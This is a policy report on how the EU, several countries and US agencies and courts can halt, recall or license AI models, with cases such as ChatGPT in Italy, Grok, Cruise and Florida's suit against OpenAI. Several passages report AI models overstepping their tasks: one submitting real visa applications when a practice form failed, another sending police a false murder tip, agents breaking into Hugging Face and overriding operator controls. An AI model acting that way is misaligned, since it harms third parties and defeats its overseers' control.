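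The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety and security, outside testing, and how companies monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office.

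Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline a simple request but must answer a request made by formal decision. Mondaq describes a similar distinction for some AI systems under the AI Act. For general-purpose models, however, Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring any Article 91 request. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told reporters that every company had replied, so no one tested whether a company could refuse.

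The Commission first spoke of recalls on 11 September, after a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents. A journalist asked whether the Act provided any means of dealing with such incidents, and the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to an AFP report quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). He did not announce a case against any company.

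On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had taken place in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that information requests always come first and that formal investigations could follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). No measure under Article 93 had become public by early December.

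The Commission may still use the power. Christoph notes that it opened cases against several large platforms soon after the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, took effect, but none of those early cases produced a fine in the first year. He also warns that the AI Office is short of staff. The organisation Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the office learns about incidents from newspapers, it will find it hard to prove that a recall is necessary. The bigger risk currently seems to be that the Commission will fail to order a halt when one is needed.

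### National authorities and risky systems

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, which are the finished products people use. A recruitment tool is a system, even if it runs on a general-purpose model that another company trained. National market-surveillance authorities supervise most systems, along with products such as toys and electrical goods.

The AI Office itself supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The national powers therefore matter most for products built on another company's model.

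Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national authority that has reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within no more than 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can ban or restrict the system on its national market.

One country's ban can then extend across the EU. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, which normally have three months to object. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified under the Act and the other countries must impose restrictions too. If somebody does, the Commission decides under Article 81, usually within six months, and its decision binds every member state.

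Article 80 of the EU AI Act covers dangerous systems that a company has wrongly classified as low-risk. Under Article 82, the authority can order a company to remove the danger from a high-risk system even if the system complies with the Act, so a compliant system can still be halted.

Regulators can enforce little with these powers for now, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), legislators postponed them because technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up their authorities. The enforcement procedure has applied since August 2026, but an authority cannot yet find a recruitment tool in breach of duties that start in December 2027.

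| Rules | Apply from | Maximum fine (whichever is higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Article 5 bans | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | €15 million or 3%, since 2 August 2026 |
| Commission powers under Articles 91 to 93 | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| New Article 5 bans on sexual imagery | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
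| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk systems in products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

Companies that released a general-purpose model before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The bans in Article 5

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. Some of the bans have exceptions, but the others are absolute, like the US Delaney Clause's ban on carcinogenic food additives.

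The two newest bans work differently. They cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Act forbids systems made for that purpose outright. General image generators can also produce this material, but legislators did not want to ban them all. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a general tool is illegal only if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get this material from it without significant technical changes, and it lacks adequate safeguards.

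In effect, the ban therefore requires providers of general tools to modify them. A provider can stay on the market by filtering outputs, cleaning its training data or detecting abuse, as long as the safeguards work reliably. Terms of use that only forbid users to make such images would probably not be enough.

*EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that national authorities and the AI Office share enforcement of the ban. On the day it took effect, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services. The makers of these apps are often small and anonymous, so they are harder to find than app stores and search engines.

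### Data-protection orders

Italy stopped a leading chatbot more than three years before the Commission gained its powers over models. Its data-protection authority, the Garante, enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 58 lets an authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so banning the processing of their data in effect bans the company from serving them. The Garante had already used this power against Replika, a companion chatbot, in February 2023.

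On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, did not tell people what it collected, and did not check users' ages to keep children out. It also cited ChatGPT's false statements about real people. OpenAI then blocked users in Italy.

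The Garante then published a list of conditions, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April, about four weeks after the order. By then OpenAI had expanded its privacy notices, given people a way to object to the use of their data for training, and begun asking Italian users to confirm their age. It had not retrained the model or solved the problem of false statements, though it now let people ask it to delete data about them that it could not correct.

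The legal dispute lasted much longer than the halt. The Garante announced a €15 million fine in December 2024, and a Rome court annulled it in March 2026. The ruling came almost three years after Italians regained access and concerned the fine, so it did not help people who lost the service in 2023.

Italy could act alone because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time. Once a company has a main office in one member state, the GDPR makes that country's authority the lead regulator. OpenAI now has its European base in Dublin, so the Irish authority leads. Italy could still impose an urgent measure within its own territory, but normally for no more than three months.

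DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had no such base when its chatbot became popular in January 2025. The Garante asked what data the company collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, after the app had disappeared from Italian app stores, the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. Such an order works less well against a company that denies the regulator's authority. The Garante set no date for the service to return, and DeepSeek reached no quick settlement like OpenAI's.

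South Korea got further with DeepSeek by negotiating. India Today's *South Korea orders DeepSeek to suspend chatbot downloads over data privacy violations* describes authorities urging the company to suspend the service and the company agreeing, despite the word "orders" in the headline. New downloads stopped on 15 February 2025, but existing users could keep using the app. The Personal Information Protection Commission, which enforces the country's privacy law, found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. DeepSeek had also passed the text of users' prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek stopped passing on the prompts and revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

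Privacy law let these regulators act quickly and tell OpenAI and DeepSeek what to fix, but it is poorly suited to other dangers. If a chatbot handled personal data lawfully but helped attackers break into hospitals, the Garante would have no obvious ground for stopping it. A data-protection authority can also halt a very useful service over a privacy breach without having to weigh what its users would lose.

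### Blocking orders in Britain, Indonesia and Malaysia

Other governments have used laws on internet content to block a chatbot. In the first days of 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, asked its chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok often did. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia blocked it the next day.

Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok under a 2020 regulation that requires online services to keep prohibited content off their systems. Malaysia's communications regulator first sent notices to X and xAI, Grok's developer, asking for safeguards. It blocked Grok after deciding that their replies relied too heavily on users reporting abuse after it happens. X later said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, after 12 days, and Indonesia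 conditionally lifted its own on 1 February, after 22 days.

In both countries officials could order the block without going to court first, although such a block does not stop users who find a way around it. In Britain, blocking a service requires a court order. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can investigate an online service and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. If that is not enough, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers stop dealing with the service. If those measures would not prevent serious harm, it can ask for an access restriction order, which requires internet providers or app stores to block the service.

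Ofcom opened an investigation into X over the Grok images on 12 January. It had still not asked a court to restrict access by the time Indonesia and Malaysia had both blocked and restored Grok. The British procedure better protects a service against a hasty or political halt, but the same safeguards make it slower. The Act also did not clearly cover every chatbot, because Parliament wrote it mainly for search engines and services where users share content with each other. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap.

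### South Korea's AI law

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, after the DeepSeek case. It lets the country's science ministry investigate an AI company and order it to stop or correct a breach. Companies' duties under the Act include labelling AI-generated content and, for models trained with very large amounts of computing power, managing risks throughout the model's life.

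The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year. A fine of that size would not persuade a large developer to withdraw a profitable model. The law's effect therefore depends on companies wanting to keep the Korean government's goodwill, as DeepSeek apparently did under the privacy law.

### China's filing and assessment before release

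China goes further than the EU by checking generative AI services before the public can use them. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this broadly enough to cover most public chatbots. The rules exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

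China's "filing" is effectively a permit rather than a notification, because a company cannot lawfully launch its service until it has a filing number. The company submits its documents and test results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which examines them and passes them to the national office. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services. It has published no comparable count of services it rejected or companies that gave up, so it is impossible to calculate a refusal rate.

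Under the technical requirements, first published in February 2024, a company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample are acceptable. It also needs one set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second, which limits overcautious filtering.

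Much of the test is political. The first category of prohibited content is material that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. A model could pass even if it were very good at finding software flaws, which was the American government's worry about Mythos 5. China's system shows that a government can run a permit scheme for hundreds of AI services without closing down its industry, but it provides much less evidence about whether such a scheme can detect dangerous capabilities.

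China also polices services after release. The Interim Measures let authorities suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation. In June 2025 the regulator announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign against misuse. Many were small apps and tools, and some had skipped the filing.

### How many countries have used such a power

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference in Beijing, compares the preparedness of 24 countries. It grades each country from S, the best, down to D on 22 indicators. One indicator covers control over deployment, including permits, mandatory safeguards and the ability to suspend or withdraw a system.

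Five of the 24 countries received an S or an A on this indicator, which tied for the lowest result among the 22 indicators. Sixteen countries reached those grades for monitoring risks. Governments seem to have found it easier to watch for problems than to build the means of stopping them.

To get an S or an A for deployment control, a country must have some arrangement for suspension, withdrawal or human takeover, and an authority must have actually suspended, withdrawn or restricted a system since the start of 2024. A government that has stopped a chatbot can get no better than a C if it has neither permit rules nor mandatory safeguards, so the five countries with an S or an A may not be the only ones that have used a halt. The assessment runs to 31 August 2026 and excludes Malaysia.

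France, Germany and Italy show the difference between having a power and using it. The comparison credits all three with the AI Act, because EU regulations apply directly in each. Italy also has its DeepSeek order, though its ChatGPT order came too early to count. The cases in Europe and Asia look like this:

| Jurisdiction | Main power to stop a released system | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Withdrawal or recall of a model under Article 93 | None public by early December 2026 |
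| Italy | Ban on processing personal data | Replika and ChatGPT in 2023, DeepSeek in 2025 |
| South Korea | Privacy law, and corrective orders under the AI Basic Act | DeepSeek downloads in 2025, by agreement |
| United Kingdom | Court order on Ofcom's application | Investigation of X over Grok in 2026 |
| Indonesia | Blocking under internet-content rules | Grok in 2026 |
| Malaysia | Blocking under communications law | Grok in 2026 |
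| China | Filing before release, suspension afterwards | Action against thousands of AI products in 2025 |

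## What regulators in the United States can order

No federal statute gives an American agency a general power to halt an AI model. The European Commission can cite Article 93, but when the US government wanted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn in June 2026, it had to use export controls. Members of Congress have since proposed a power to halt models, for instance in the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026. *United States*, a survey of the new rules by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, reports that none of these bills had become law by November.

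American authorities rely on powers that legislators created for cars, shops, medical devices and exports. Some of these powers are strong, but each covers an AI system only when it is part of something the older law regulates.

### Executive Order 14,409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Anthropic directive. Section 3 creates a federal review of frontier models before their release. Section 3(c) states that the section does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models, including frontier models.

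The clause prevents officials from citing section 3 as authority for a permit, but it does not forbid a permit that rests on another law. Commerce could therefore impose a licence requirement on Anthropic under the 2018 export-control Act without breaching the order's text, although a developer who read the order on 2 June would have had good reason not to expect one.

Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes the steps of the review. Agencies first build a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together.

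The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines, and it gives officials no power to block a release even if the test results alarm them. Its only coercive part is a requirement, described in Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), that the Attorney General give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Such a prosecution could send an attacker to prison without stopping sales of the model.

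The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic turned this "voluntary" scheme into de facto licensing. The argument is persuasive about developers' incentives, because the head of BIS told Congress that companies now knew what tools the government had. But it overstates the government's legal power. The Anthropic letter restricted access by foreigners, so a developer that could verify its users' nationality could refuse the review and still lawfully serve Americans.

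### The incident-reporting demand of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 Axios reported that the White House was making AI developers disclose incidents involving their models. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) described a statement from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump had announced five days earlier.

Anthropic's disclosures had prompted the statement. During a test, one of its models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. In July, another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and Anthropic did not detect this until late September.

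The statement requires companies to report incidents immediately and repair the harm. It also expects them to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The force called reporting a national security obligation and warned that it would not tolerate delay. But the statement specifies no penalty or means of enforcement, as Aydogan (2026) noted in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

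Press accounts of the statement mention no statute or regulation behind it either. Trump created the force himself, and Congress has given it no power to make binding rules or impose fines, so "mandate" is too strong a word. A company that ignored the demand would anger officials who have other powers, but it is hard to identify a federal rule the company would have broken. The demand concerns reports and repairs, and it gives nobody authority to halt a model.

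The force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It asked Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to build the reporting system that the statement had assumed. A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that they cover cases in which an AI agent takes significant actions without instruction and overrides its operator's controls, even if no outsider is affected. The agencies advise companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system, but the company still decides when to restart.

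In November the force softened its approach and urged agencies to limit companies' liability for security incidents for the next 12 months so that companies would report them, according to Bloomberg reporting carried in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. This makes sense because a candid report sets out what failed and what the engineers knew, and Hoefer points out that a prosecutor could find it as useful as a safety researcher would. However, leniency weakens the threat that was supposed to make reporting compulsory. According to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report at the end of November.

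The administration has emphasized self-regulation more. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September. At a meeting in early December, companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and they want an independent compliance committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

### Suspending a permit: Cruise

California's suspension of Cruise shows how quickly an authority can act when a company already needs its permission. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

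The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that companies need to run driverless cars on public roads. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, with immediate effect. Its regulations allow this when there is an unreasonable risk to public safety. The department found that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had not shown it the footage of the dragging at their first meeting, but Cruise disputed this.

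The DMV did not need a court's approval, and Cruise was entitled to a hearing only after the suspension. The order had no end date, so Cruise had to satisfy the department before it could resume driverless operation. It could still test cars with a safety driver behind the wheel. Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused its driverless service across the country, including in states whose regulators had not ordered it to stop. It never resumed commercial driverless rides, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

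The suspension came three weeks after the crash because, according to the department, it first had to learn what the car had done, and the company held the evidence. Legal procedure accounted for little of the delay. A regulator of frontier models would face the same difficulty, and it would probably be worse, because there may be no witnesses outside the company when a model misbehaves on the company's own servers.

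### Changing a product already sold: Tesla

Federal law does not require a permit for a new car model. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the safety standards and start selling them, so the regulator, NHTSA, has to find a defect afterwards.

NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after several Teslas hit stationary emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes and judged that Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, did too little to make drivers pay attention. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to a recall in December 2023. If Tesla had refused, the agency could have ordered a recall after hearing the company's case, and Tesla could have contested the order in court.

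The investigation lasted 28 months, but the remedy reached many cars within days because Tesla sent it over the air. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the remedy worked, after crashes involving cars that had received the update. The agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse part of it.

A developer can change a hosted model just as quickly, and an official who orders a new filter faces the same question of whether the fix works. Someone has to test the modified system, and the order should specify what happens if it fails. NHTSA learned from crash reports from ordinary roads that the first fix might be inadequate, but outsiders seldom see the requests that get past a model's filters.

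### Deleting models and banning their use: the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. This authority is the closest federal law comes to a power over all commercial AI, and the FTC has used it to make companies destroy models.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company told users it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they switched the feature on, when for most users it was on by default and could not be switched off. The company also kept photos from deactivated accounts that it had promised to delete. It used faces from users' pictures to develop recognition technology, which it sold to businesses. Under a settlement that became final in May 2021, Everalbum had to delete the photos from deactivated accounts, the face data it had extracted without users' express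 consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' pictures.

Deleting only the photos would have let the company keep most of what it had gained from them, because the trained model could work without them. The order removed that gain, though a regulator may not be able to verify that every copy of a model is gone.

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, bought face-recognition systems to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the systems produced thousands of false matches between 2012 and 2020, and staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers. In one case employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas. In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to stop using face recognition for security for five years and to delete the images it had collected, along with algorithms developed from them.

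Both orders came too late to work as emergency stops. Everalbum had closed the Ever app in 2020, and Rite Aid had stopped using its system the same year. Both orders were also settlements, so no court had to decide how far the FTC's power over algorithms extends. In an urgent case, the FTC can ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction, but it has not tried this against a frontier model.

The FTC would have difficulty proving that a developer acted unfairly by releasing a model that could be misused. The law defines a practice as unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC would therefore have to weigh the model's usefulness to millions of people against the risk that a few might misuse it. If the developer had lied about its safeguards, the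 FTC would have a stronger case for deception, which requires no such weighing. It could not bring a deception case against a developer that had honestly described a dangerous model.

The FTC's priorities also change with its leadership. In December 2025 it set aside an order it had issued under the previous administration against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake reviews. Shorouk News reports that by autumn 2026 the FTC was preparing for possible legal action against AI companies over product safety.

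### Approving changes in advance: medical devices

The FDA has the fullest set of powers over AI, but only over medical products. Most AI software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment needs the agency's clearance or approval before sale. If the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a product would cause serious harm or death, it can order the company to stop distributing it immediately. The company can have a hearing within ten days, and the agency can then turn the order into a recall.

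Developers keep retraining AI software, but a change that could significantly affect a device's safety normally requires a new FDA review, which discourages improvements. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve planned changes along with the device. The developer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with three parts: a description of the changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The developer can then make any change that follows the plan without seeking approval again.

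For example, the developer of a program that looks for tumours in chest scans might plan to retrain it on images from new makes of scanner, and commit to releasing the new version only if it finds at least as many tumours as the old one in a fixed set of test scans. Extending the program to look for heart disease too would require a new review.

These plans weaken the objection that a permit must freeze a product on the day of approval. They would work less well for frontier models because they require a developer to know beforehand what will change and how to test it. A developer cannot easily describe the abilities of a general model it has not yet trained.

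### State laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, but none lets an official stop a release. Perez finds that state AI statutes require reporting, assessment or disclosure but give no one the power to interrupt a system.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

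California's law defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. On that reading, the law gives the state little warning of similar incidents.

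The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and brought the text close to California's. The final law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

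Even under the original ban, the developer would have judged the risk itself, without needing a permit, and the state would have had to sue if it disagreed. But the ban would have given the attorney general a legal standard for challenging the release. The final law lets the state punish a developer for failing to publish or report, but not for releasing a dangerous model.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. Tam describes these as compliance audits, which examine whether the developer has met its obligations. A bad audit may embarrass a company or support a fine, but the law does not require a developer to pass an audit before a release.

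As introduced in 2025, California bill SB 813 would let private bodies approved and supervised by the attorney general certify AI models whose developers applied voluntarily. Certification would give a developer some protection from lawsuits over injuries. If the body withdrew the certification, the developer would lose this protection but could keep offering the model.

California may go further. On 18 November 2026 it published recommendations for legislation to fill what it called a gap in federal oversight. According to Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, they include safety standards, continuing supervision of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. The Trump administration wants a single light-touch national standard instead.

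### Florida's request to stop OpenAI's training

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought a court-ordered halt without relying on an AI statute. He sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, after prosecutors reviewed the ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University. On 28 September he asked a state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continued.

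Florida Attorney General Uthmeier's main request was for the court to stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. In effect, the order would require a permit for AI development, but only for OpenAI. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), he also asked the court to bar the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from misrepresenting the chatbot's safety or human qualities.

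The Florida attorney general is suing OpenAI partly under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT while hiding serious risks. It also claims negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. The motion cites the Hugging Face break-in and quotes OpenAI's leaders, including Altman's statement that the company should not train models without an extremely strong case that humans can control them.

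These claims support some of the requested orders much better than others. If OpenAI misled Floridians about safety, a court could sensibly order it to stop making those statements or to keep children off the service. Misleading advertising is a weaker basis for banning OpenAI from training new models, and most of that training takes place outside Florida. Tom's Hardware also points out that the injunction provision in Florida's trade-practices law is effective only "throughout the state".

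Three days before the motion, OpenAI had announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models. The pause made the request less urgent, but OpenAI could resume training whenever it judged its own safeguards sufficient. Uthmeier wanted an outsider to make that judgement.

The company had also tried to move the lawsuit to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). No ruling on the injunction had become public by early December.

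### The test for a preliminary injunction

A preliminary injunction lets a judge stop an activity before a trial decides whether it is unlawful. The standard in federal courts comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 2008 Supreme Court decision. Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar during training off southern California because it could injure whales and other marine mammals. They argued, among other things, that the Navy should have prepared a full environmental impact statement first. The lower courts ordered the Navy to shut down the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards.

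The Supreme Court reversed the part of the order that the Navy had challenged. It held that anyone asking for a preliminary injunction must show four things:

1. They are likely to win the case.
2. They are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides favours them.
4. The injunction is in the public interest.

The Supreme Court said the lower courts had used too lenient a standard by accepting a "possibility" of irreparable harm. It also gave great weight to the Navy's judgement that it needed realistic training, and concluded that this interest plainly outweighed the harm to the animals and the people who study them.

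The second requirement, that harm be likely, can prevent a court from stopping a model that poses a small risk of catastrophe. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and the loss would be 20 units from the disaster and 1 unit from wrongly stopping the model. The expected loss is $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ units from leaving it running and $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ units from stopping it. Stopping is the better choice, but a judge who followed *Winter* strictly would refuse the order, because a harm with a 10 percent probability is not likely. Some federal appeals courts accept a weaker legal case when the hardships strongly favour the plaintiff, but they still require likely harm.

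Florida's courts use a similar test of their own. They have been more lenient with public authorities, and in some cases have presumed irreparable harm when a government was enforcing a law. That would help Uthmeier, though he would still have to show that he will probably win.

The same test applies when a company asks a federal court to suspend a government halt. Legion used the test's language in June when it called the loss of Fable 5 "irreparable". In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, even without hearing the other side, but an order issued without that hearing normally expires after 14 days.

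### The powers compared

| Power | Holder | Trigger | Speed | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence requirement | Commerce Department | Risk to national security or of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Hours | Court challenge; no ruling yet on hosted models |
| Suspension of driverless permits | California DMV | Unreasonable risk to public safety | Immediate once ordered; 22 days after the Cruise crash | Hearing afterwards |
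| Vehicle recall | NHTSA | Safety defect or breach of a safety standard | 28 months for Tesla | Company heard before an order, then courts |
| Order to delete a model or stop using it | FTC, by settlement or after litigation | Unfair or deceptive practice | Often years | Courts |
| Order to stop distributing a medical device | FDA | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Immediate | Hearing within ten days, then courts |
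| Fines under SB 53 and the RAISE Act | State attorneys general | Failure to publish or report | No power to stop a release | Courts |
| Preliminary injunction | A judge, at a plaintiff's request | The four-part test | Hours for a restraining order, otherwise weeks or months | Appeal |

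## The case for requiring approval before release

No American law requires a developer to get approval before it releases a frontier model. People who want such a law argue that a regulator who waits until after release may be too late to prevent the worst harm. A halt order can stop a hosted model from answering new requests, but it can't take back a working exploit or instructions for growing a pathogen that somebody has already received.

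Supporters also argue that competition discourages caution. Suppose two developers have equally good models, and each would spend two more months on testing if the other did the same. A company that tested alone would lose customers to its rival during those two months, so both release early. An approval requirement would make both wait. The argument is weaker when the rival is foreign, because the requirement would bind that rival only in the countries that adopt it.

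Regulators who act after release also tend to act late. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points out that the United States created the FAA in response to a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon. People could learn from air disasters because each crash did limited damage. Mark and Scher doubt that people would get a second chance with an AI system more intelligent than humans. To get a permit, a company also has to supply its evidence first. After the Cruise crash, by contrast, California's regulator needed video that the company held.

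### Amodei's change of mind

The best-known recent case for a power to block releases is *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 10 June 2026. It compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. Amodei wants mandatory third-party testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse a release.

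He had previously preferred laws that only required developers to disclose their tests and safety procedures. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law would probably have missed the important ones. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary rules, where minor requirements could take up most of the effort. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, showed how much damage a frontier model could do to cybersecurity. That is good evidence for one of his four dangers, but he says only that biological risks "may soon follow", so his old worry about legislating too early still partly applies to them.

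The proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Amodei wanted the power limited to the four dangers, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Two days later the Commerce Department forced his company to withdraw its newest models under a law with no such limits.

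### The licensing proposals

At a Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an agency to license the most capable AI models. The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a licensing plan that September. According to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023), the plan covered "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. A rule that used GPT-4 as its benchmark would by now cover many small, cheap models.

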